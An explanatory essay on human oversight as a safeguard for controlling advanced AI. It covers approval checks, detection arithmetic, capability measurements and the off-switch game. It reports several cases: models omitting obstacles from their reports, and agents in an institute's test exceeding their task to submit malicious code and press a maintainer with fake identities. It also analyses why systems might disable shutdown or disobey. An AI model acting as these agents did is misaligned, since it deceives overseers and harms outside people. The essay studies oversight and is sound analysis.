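# Human reasoning as a safeguard for controlling advanced AI

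## What controlling an AI system by human judgement involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The underlying division of labour dates from 1960, when the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which machines did the routine work while people set the goals and performed the evaluations, as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. Many plans for controlling advanced AI keep this division, with the system doing the work and a person examining it and stopping the system when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard".

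Suppose a programmer's server has run out of disk space and she sets a coding agent to work on it. A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans a job, then writes and runs commands with little direction. After twenty minutes, the agent pauses for her to approve or refuse a command that would delete a folder called "old-backup". The explanation on her screen is that the folder's contents duplicate files elsewhere, but it holds the firm's only copy of last year's invoices, so she should refuse.

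The programmer is a human in the loop because the agent waits for her decision before it acts. She would be a human on the loop if the firm let the agent run deletions by itself while she watched a log and had a stop button. In that case, the agent would delete the invoices even if she had stepped away, instead of waiting for her to return.

Writers use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace three traditions that have merged under the term: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. Someone who rates a model's answers for a future training run is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but cannot stop anything the model does today. Control depends on whether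 the system waits for a person's decision before it acts.

The firm could also have protected the invoices without consulting her. A nightly copy on a disk that the agent has no permission to alter would have made the deletion harmless, and a script that blocks the deletion of any file that has no second copy would have prevented it. Both are technical controls, which work without a person judging the case at that moment. Other examples are isolation, automated monitors and proof checkers (programs that verify each step of a formal proof). People still design these controls and decide what they must prevent, but they make those judgements earlier, for a whole class of cases, and usually with more time to think.

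Gaube and colleagues make the definition of oversight more demanding in two ways. First, oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign someone the role and train them for it. Second, they judge the effectiveness of oversight, including an approval box, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They call decisions like the programmer's real-time oversight, and distinguish them from slower work such as studying weeks of logs and then retraining the system. The slower work can prevent similar losses later, but it comes too late to save this folder.

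### The five steps of a human check

The programmer can save the invoices only if the case reaches her, she attends to it, she has the skill to assess it, she judges it correctly, and the people and software around her comply with her refusal.

The hardest failure to notice is a case that never reaches the reviewer, the person who examines an AI system's output or proposed action. If the firm has put deletions on a list of commands that need no approval, no approval box appears. The deletion may also be two hundred lines into a script when the box shows only the script's name. Or the request may leave out the facts that matter. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026, which found them more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A reviewer often has little to go on except the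 system's own report.

A person may not read an approval request carefully even when it contains all the information they need, for example when it is the fortieth request of the afternoon and the first thirty-nine were harmless. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many prompts that they stop looking closely at them, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Skill and correct judgement are easy to confuse. To assess the request, the programmer must know how to search the server for duplicates and that files with the same name may have different contents. She may know this and still approve the request because the explanation in the box is fluent and plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who had the skill to look further, but treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed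 its tests. A novice might refuse out of nervousness and happen to be right, but a safeguard cannot depend on that.

Lastly, a reviewer's correct refusal has to change the outcome. The agent might reach the same result by a different command, or a manager with a deadline might overrule her. If she is "on the loop", monitoring the agent as it acts instead of approving each command, she might press the stop button a second after the agent has deleted a folder.

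Gaube and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, listing three preconditions for monitoring (the information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly) and two for intervention (the overseer is able to act, and the action is feasible in the circumstances). In their scheme, expertise is partly the ability to interpret the information and partly the ability to carry out the remedy. Under either division, a single failure is enough to defeat the check.

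A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Experiments on reviewers typically yield a detection rate, the share of the wrong or harmful cases in front of a reviewer that the reviewer catches. That covers attention, skill and judgement together, but neither the arrival of the case nor what happens after the objection. Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer in time, *d* the detection rate, and *h* the share of correct objections that take effect. Then

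share of harmful actions stopped = *r* × *d* × *h*.

If, for illustration, *r* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.9, the check stops about 43 per cent of harmful actions. A study of the reviewers alone would find that they catch 80 per cent of the harmful actions they see. Better reviewers could not raise the total above 54 per cent, because 40 per cent of harmful actions never reach them and 10 per cent of their objections have no effect.

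The formula simplifies practice, since the factors affect one another. A firm that raises *r* by sending every command for approval also lengthens the queue, and *d* is likely to fall as the reviewer tires. A high detection rate is also not enough by itself, because a programmer who refused every request would catch every harmful one but get no work out of the agent. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a model from psychology that counts both misses and false alarms as errors. The most demanding form of effectiveness they describe requires the overseer to correct bad outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either could separately.

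### Work near or beyond the reviewer's own level

A reviewer who could have done a task can, if necessary, check the work by redoing it. In 2026, AI systems increasingly produce work that reviewers can't practically redo, and some that they can't redo at all.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in a large set, then fits a curve for each AI agent relating task length to the chance of success. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. After METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and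 that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The figure of "a week" needs caution and is less well established than the pace of growth. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Cotra (2026), also of METR, had given part of the reason in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Its estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In an outside re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in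 the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The figure is lower for everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 put the success rate of its agents, working on their own, at 46 per cent for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. If a working week is forty hours, the tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time are at most a tenth as long as METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, whereas real work is messier. He may well be right, but the reviewer's job is still hard, because more than half of the agents' attempts at these tasks fail and someone has to work out which. That person may also have several agents to watch. By mid-October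 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen, according to a Russian summary of the company's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In computer security, AI systems now do work that most reviewers can't judge. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts, in a median time of about fifteen hours. The institute tested the model without the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks. Its staff had not planted a route in, so a person following the attack would have had no known solution to compare it with.

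People keep an advantage in work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is somewhat reassuring, since reviewing an AI system's work is largely a matter of judgement. But a reviewer has to understand a result to judge it well, and the longer and more technical the work, the less of it a reviewer can take in.

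### Three separate claims

Arguments about human control often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The necessity claim is that an AI system can't be kept under control without human judgement. The sufficiency claim is that a person who examines the system's work and can stop it is a sufficient safeguard. The practice claim is that human judgement is a safeguard only while people continue to reason for themselves.

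The example of the programmer's server shows that human judgement can be necessary without being sufficient, and the reverse. Suppose the firm has promised a client to keep the invoices, and only the people who made the promise know about it. No program could detect that the folder matters, so human judgement is necessary, but it is not sufficient because the person who remembers the promise may still click "approve" on the fortieth box. Suppose instead that the agent makes one request a day, the programmer checks each one carefully and catches every mistake, and her refusals always take effect. Her check is then sufficient, but it is not necessary if a nightly backup would have saved the invoices anyway.

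Whether a skill needs practice is also a separate question from whether it is necessary. Someone who stops writing code may well lose the ability to spot errors by reading it. But where a proof checker can establish that a program meets its specification, the firm can accept losing some of that ability, so the practice claim is true of code reading and the necessity claim is false. The necessity claim can also be true when the practice claim is false. Only the firm's owner can decide whether she would rather lose the old invoices or pay for a larger disk, and she needs no practice at programming to decide.

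An experiment in which reviewers miss most errors is strong evidence that human judgement is not a sufficient safeguard, but it doesn't show that human judgement is unnecessary. It may only show that a necessary safeguard is working poorly. Tong reports from meta-analysis that people working with AI tend to do worse on judgement and decision tasks than the AI alone, which suggests that they introduce errors as well as failing to catch them. Even so, oversight exists to catch the rare action that does lasting damage, and average accuracy on ordinary decisions is a poor guide to whether a person would stop it.

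Gaube and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both hold that safety currently requires human oversight, that an overseer's mere presence does not provide it, and that using AI can erode the expertise overseers depend on. The first and third claims together create a problem, because each task handed to an agent may weaken the expertise of the people who must check that agent. One way to avoid this problem is to deny that oversight is necessary. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the view that vigilant oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at alignment, which means making systems pursue what people intend. They reply that this view relies on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will still fail in some cases.

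## Why human judgement is held to be decisive

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) that human oversight of AI should be permanent, because some of their reasons for it would hold however capable the systems became. They side with the more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". They name as opponents Liu and colleagues, who argued for fully autonomous AI in 2023, and Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that could reliably follow the laws of war.

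Writers give five arguments for requiring human judgement and often combine them, although the arguments support different arrangements. If sound, some justify having a person watch a system as it acts, while others justify only having people decide its purpose beforehand.

### People set the standard

One argument for treating human judgement as decisive is that the standards for an AI system's behaviour come from people. Calling an action right means saying that it meets some standard, such as what a user asked for, what a law requires, or what those affected would accept. Measurements of the system can't show by themselves whether it has behaved well, because somebody has to say what good behaviour would have been.

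In the public lecture *Taming AI*, Jones (2026) points out that people define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as success long before anyone uses the system. Jones wants the people it will affect to take part in these decisions. Adewumi and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they criticise Riesen for not stating whose laws of war his weapons would follow, or how anyone would validate that they did. The same idea underlies their gravest worry, that a system might develop its own objectives. Such a system might pursue its new goal flawlessly, and its behaviour would then be wrong only by a human standard.

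A system might learn the standard and then apply it without further help. Developers already attempt something like this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that would score well. Jones calls what the system learns a "shadow" of human judgement, because it approximates what people appear to prefer. If raters tend to like confident answers, the system may learn to sound confident when they wanted accuracy, so someone has to compare what it learned with actual human judgement.

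But the right to set a standard doesn't give someone the skill to check whether it has been met. A couple who commission a house decide how many bedrooms it will have, but they hire a surveyor to check whether the beams will hold. The argument supports human authority over an AI system's aims, but leaves open whether a person, an instrument or another program should check the result.

A defender of human judgement can answer that nobody writes a standard down completely. A shop owner may never have thought to forbid an agent from putting a discount code in a letter of condolence, but she would know at once it was wrong. When she reads the letter, she checks the agent's work and extends her standard at the same time, so no one else could have done the checking for her. This is a good answer for questions of taste, value and purpose, provided she sees the letter, but it has little force for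 questions of fact, such as what a ship is carrying.

### People and machines make different mistakes

The usual argument for a human check on questions of fact is that people and machines make different mistakes, so a person will catch some of the errors a system misses. Jones gives a reason to expect this difference when he describes human intelligence as embodied, situated and bound up with consequence and responsibility. Gaube and colleagues describe the hope that a person and a system together will outperform either alone, which also depends on this difference. A second check adds less the more often both miss the same case.

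Adewumi and colleagues argue for human oversight on the grounds that systems that learn from human data pick up human bias and prejudice. This is also a reason to doubt such oversight, because a reviewer with the same prejudice as the system will see nothing wrong in its output, and neither will catch the resulting errors.

A more serious objection is that machine errors can be harder to see because they differ from human ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing outputs. A person who doesn't know the answer often hesitates, while a language model may state an invention as smoothly as a fact. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which can lead reviewers to repeat the system's mistakes.

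This seems to have happened in the US military in the spring of 2026, according to a CNN article published that September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

During the war with Iran, an analyst in US Special Operations Command was studying intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East when they put a question to an AI chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The report's familiar format apparently made the analysis look like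 conventional intelligence, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they halted the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

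The analyst and then the commanders accepted the false finding before the officials rejected it. All of them were human, so a general difference between human and machine errors can't explain why only the officials caught it. The material in front of them differed. The analyst had the intelligence about the manifest but read it alongside the chatbot's conclusion. The commanders had a finished report in the usual form, with no obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. The officials traced the conclusion back to the evidence for it. They had not produced the report themselves, and the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have made them more careful.

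The published accounts don't explain why the officials examined the sources, which would be the most useful fact to know. The check should work again if it is a routine step before any boarding, but it may not if it depended on one officer's hunch. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence.

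The best-known rescue of this kind took place on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radar picked up nothing in the minutes that followed. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

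Petrov, like the officials in 2026, checked the machine's output against information it had not supplied, in his case knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. This suggests a narrower version of the argument, in which a check is valuable because it draws on separate evidence. People often have such evidence, because they know things about the world that nobody has entered into the system. But a person who sees only the system's output may have none. A machine with its own source of data may also provide separate evidence, as the Soviet ground radar did when its readings counted against an attack.

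### Failures that nobody listed

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents need human supervision because of how developers build them. An agent is useful because it can handle many kinds of task without step-by-step instructions, but this also means no one can list in advance everything it might do or every way it might fail. Testing long sequences of actions thoroughly costs more than most organisations using agents can afford. People who review only the finished output also miss errors, so Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to assess the agent's actions while it is running.

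The argument applies to some systems much more than to others. Jones contrasts general-purpose language models with medical imaging software, which developers can test and certify because it has a clear task and measurable results. Language models have no single correct answer to test against, so he recommends containing them by filtering their inputs and outputs, monitoring them, and keeping people involved in the decisions.

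An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows what an unlisted failure can look like. Staff were comparing two simulated networks used to test models' hacking ability, and ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

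Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* shows that the maintainer's refusal depended on a warning from someone else. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he came across the proposed change, saw that it hid malware and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, so he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It confirmed his original suspicion, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

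AISI's staff had not anticipated that an agent would use its internet access in this way, but people outside the institute still recognised the danger, which gives the argument some support. However, Demir recognised a familiar kind of attack. Programmers already know to look for hidden malware, and he believed he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. The incident provides no evidence about whether people would recognise a failure that was new to everyone, which would be much harder.

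An agent's flexibility makes it hard to watch as well as hard to test. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe agents that generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and overseers who often can't find out why an agent changed its plan. Overseers may therefore miss the failures that nobody could predict.

Some other safeguards also work without a list of failures. AISI could have blocked the whole episode by limiting the sites that its agents could reach, without anyone imagining false identities, and it is now building controls of this kind. But any limit must still permit some actions. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, and an agent may find an unforeseen use for whatever access remains. Human recognition is most valuable among the actions that the limits permit.

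### Every safeguard is someone's decision

Someone decided what each technical control should block, and someone accepted that it worked well enough to rely on. If either judged badly, the control has the same fault. Trusting a technical control therefore means trusting somebody's judgement. One of Jones's physical examples is a nuclear reactor's control rods, which limit what the reactor can do whatever its operators intend. But engineers have to design those limits well, and he cites Chernobyl as a warning of what happens when they fail. Similarly, a proof checker can establish only the property that someone has specified.

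AISI's account of its own incident supports this. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, its staff gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and AISI admits that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs they had also misconfigured the instructions, so that the challenge wrongly appeared impossible to solve without exceeding the intended task. This error can't fully explain the incident, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

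Human decisions do come first, but that is no reason to think that they are good or that a person should make more of them while the system runs. Every bridge depends on an engineer's judgement, and nobody infers that an engineer should approve each lorry that crosses it. At AISI, human judgement was the weak part of the arrangement. An automated monitor raised the first alarm on 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour.

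The argument does support taking more care over the decisions that people make in advance, and regularly revisiting them as the systems change. AISI has applied this lesson by requiring staff to justify internet access for a test, where previously it was the default.

### The power to refuse

The remaining argument is that people control AI only for as long as they maintain the abilities it could replace. To control something, a person must be able to refuse it, and refusal is a real option only for someone who can manage without it. People who hand over a task for long enough may lose the ability to do it themselves. They would still have the formal right to refuse, but could not use it in practice.

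Jones comes close to this position. He treats a driving licence as a declaration that the holder has the skill and judgement to stay in control of a car. As cars take over the driving, he says, people change from operators into passive supervisors and then into passengers. He fears that they will become less attentive, less skilled and less willing to question, and so give up control without a struggle. Adewumi and colleagues cite work by Fernández Llorca and Gómez that similarly suggests people's sense of agency declines as systems become more autonomous.

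The rescues of 2026 fit the idea that people must be able to refuse without losing too much. AISI could immediately cut off internal access to its most capable models because it stood to lose only some testing. The officials who halted the boarding gave up one operation. A hospital that could no longer schedule surgery without its AI system would find it far harder to switch the system off because of a suspicion. Even a firm with highly skilled staff may depend on a system for commercial reasons.

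The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people can manage without a system only if they can do its work themselves. A hospital can do without the electricity grid for a while because it owns a generator, and its surgeons don't need to know how the generator works. An organisation can likewise keep an older program, a second supplier or a small trained reserve of staff. People can also refuse a single action while still relying on the system for everything else, as the programmer does when she rejects one deletion and lets the agent finish the job. The argument therefore makes a strong case for keeping some fallback, but a weaker one for requiring everyone who uses an AI system to stay able to do its work. Human skill is only one kind of fallback, though for some tasks it may be the only one available.

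### How much a rescue proves

Stories like Petrov's are influential in debates about human control. A single good case proves that a person can correctly overrule a machine under pressure. It can also show how. In each case here, the person looked beyond the machine's conclusion to other evidence: the intelligence behind a report, the code behind a reassuring explanation, or what a real attack would probably look like.

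These cases can't show how often people catch such errors, because an error that nobody catches may never be reported. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the project's users might have run it for months without knowing. CNN's sources, as reported by The Maritime Executive, said there had been earlier errors comparable to the one about the ship, but the public does not know how many there were or how many of them people acted on.

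A list of rescues is poor evidence about the detection rate. Ten rescues could mean that reviewers caught half of 20 errors or 1 per cent of 1,000, and the newspapers would carry the same ten stories in either case. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 doesn't show the detection rate either, because it measures how often agents misbehaved in one unusual test, not how often people caught them.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the rescuer. Petrov had no power to launch a missile, and his superiors might have doubted the warning as he did. If Demir had found an internship, another programmer might have spotted the malicious code. AISI judges that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

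Human judgement has also led to disasters. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, the Soviet air defence forces in which he served mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. A fighter pilot shot it down on their orders, killing all 269 people on board. Humans were in the loop throughout, so anyone who uses the events of that month as evidence about human judgement has to count both decisions.

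A fair count would also have to include uncaught errors, which someone has to search for. After the July incident, AISI's staff searched the records of all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert analysis. They are now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

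## When deferring to a human makes a system safer: the formal conditions

A simple model can show what determines whether an AI system should wait for a person before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that can disable its own off switch, and works out when it would do better to leave the switch alone. Almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to disable the switch, since it achieves nothing once someone has turned it off. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, has summarised the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

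### The off-switch game

The game's two players are a human and a robot, which stands for any AI system. They face one possible action, such as deleting a folder. Its value to the human is *U*, which is positive if the action would leave her better off and negative if worse off. She knows *U* but can't write down her preferences completely. The robot aims to get the best outcome for her, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*.

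The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting her, which yields *U*.
- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. If she allows the action, the result is again *U*. If she switches the robot off, the result is 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[*U*]. Waiting is worth E[π(*U*)*U*], because the action counts only when she allows it. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better option that leaves her out:

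Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot does best to wait when Δ is positive, which can't happen if she presses the switch at random. Suppose she allows 70 per cent of actions regardless of their value. Waiting then yields 0.7 × E[*U*], which lies between E[*U*] and 0, so either acting immediately or switching off is at least as good. Waiting for her decision helps only if she is more likely to allow good actions than bad ones.

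The paper's first theorem covers a perfectly rational human, who allows every good action and stops every bad one. Compared with acting at once, waiting for her avoids all the losses from bad actions. Compared with the robot switching itself off, waiting secures all the gains from good ones. The incentive is therefore the smaller of those two amounts:

Δ = min( Pr(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], Pr(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] )

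Here Pr means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that". Neither amount can be negative, so waiting never leaves the robot worse off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is 99 per cent confident that it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

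The incentive to defer disappears if the robot is certain what the action is worth. Putting a known *U* into the definition of Δ gives −*U*(1 − π(*U*)) for a good action and *U*π(*U*) for a bad one. (The paper swaps these two cases, although its conclusion is right.) Neither expression can be positive, and each equals zero only if the human is sure to decide correctly. The robot therefore learns nothing by asking the human, and it loses value if she might make a mistake.

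### A human who makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and some are in no position to judge whether a system should be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, since a toddler could hardly understand a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond to it properly.

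To model less extreme cases they use a "noisily rational" human, whose chance of allowing an action rises smoothly with its value:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The number β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her choice becomes closer to a coin toss. If β is 10, she allows an action worth +10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time.

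The second theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

The variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty. The slope of π, written π′, is how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, so E[π′] measures how well her decisions track that value. *C* is a correction, in which she overrules the robot's best guess by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. |μ| is the size of the robot's average estimate, ignoring its sign.

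The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution: E[π(*U*)*U*] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ. Subtracting μ from E[π(*U*)*U*] leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, which is worth 0, and she corrects it by allowing the action.

The first term in the theorem is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge. The second is what it would lose if her corrections were random. In the toddler's case, σ² is small because the car has little uncertainty about whether it should drive safely to school, and E[π′] is close to zero because the toddler's button presses have little to do with the driving. If the toddler is as likely to press the button as not, Δ is about −μ/2, so the button halves the value of the journey.

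A robot has a stronger incentive to defer when it is more uncertain, but a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it defer more but do less good, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The noisily rational model makes human reviewers look more reliable than they are. The modelled human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With β at 10, she would allow an action worth −50 less than once in a hundred times. A real reviewer may approve a disastrous deletion as readily as a trivial one if both look harmless.

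### When a reviewer is worth waiting for

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replace the bell curve with any beliefs the robot might hold, and the smooth error rate with human reliability that can differ between good and bad actions. In the proof of their main theorem, the value of waiting is the gains from good actions the human allows minus the losses from bad actions she allows.

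Suppose an agent's proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A careful reviewer allows 95 per cent of good actions and blocks 60 per cent of bad ones, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 6.55. The table compares her with other reviewers, first for this agent and then for an improved one whose actions are bad only one time in 100.

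| Reviewer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions stopped | Value if 1 action in 10 is bad | Value if 1 action in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one who approves everything | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 9.40 |
| Careless | 90% | 10% | 3.60 | 8.46 |
| Careful | 95% | 60% | 6.55 | 9.21 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 9.00 | 9.90 |

The careless reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because the good work she blocks is worth more than the harm she prevents. The reviewer who approves everything makes no difference in this calculation, though in practice she costs the firm a salary and may give it false confidence.

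The last column is less obvious. When one action in ten is bad, the careful reviewer prevents losses averaging 3 per action and blocks gains averaging 0.45. When one in 100 is bad, she prevents losses of only 0.3 and blocks gains of almost 0.5. Her accuracy is unchanged, but waiting for her now lowers the total, and a firm that measured only her detection rate would not notice.

Whether the human overseer is still worth having depends on how bad the rare failures are. If one action in 100 is bad, she provides a net benefit only if the harm from a bad action is greater than 82.5. If one in 1,000 is bad, the threshold is about 830. The usual argument for human oversight of reliable systems is that the remaining failures may be catastrophic.

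That defence has an upper limit too. Suppose a failure costs 3,000 for the agent that goes wrong once in 100 actions. The careful reviewer still misses 40 per cent of the failures, so the average action is worth about −2.6 even with her review. The best option is then the third move in the game, not acting at all. For this agent and this reviewer, waiting for her is the best choice only when a failure costs between 82.5 and about 2,350. Above that, the firm needs a better check or should forbid the action.

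### A system with the wrong aims

All these results assume that the robot's payoff is the human's payoff. Suppose training instead gave an agent the goal of completing deletions, so it scores 1 if a deletion goes ahead and 0 if not. It scores 1 by acting at once. If it waits for the human's decision, its expected score is the probability that she says yes, which is at most 1. The more bad deletions her knowledge of the invoices lets her recognise, the more the agent loses by asking her. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the systems that most need correcting to defer.

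A small mistake in an otherwise well-designed system can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a programming error. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, a system infers what a person values from what she does. Carey's example has a system choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and gives an order. But one time in ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the system values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

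The faulty system is still uncertain, as the off-switch game recommends, but both of the values it considers possible favour the risky action, so no order from the human can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can add in all the others.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down whenever it disobeys. This strategy has an average value of 0.9. It still fails if the faulty system can avoid reaching the point where she could shut it down. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible being correct, for instance one small module that engineers have verified. Developers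 also try to train systems to accept correction.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders, infers the human's preferences from them, and then does whatever it estimates is best for her. If its model of her is correct, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, but it can go wrong if the model leaves out something she cares about. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The more erratic she is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although it takes longer to learn what she wants.

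The advantage can turn into a loss when the model is wrong. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The programmer's agent could make the first mistake if its model included disk space and duplicate files but not promises to clients. It would then treat her order to keep the old invoices as an error.

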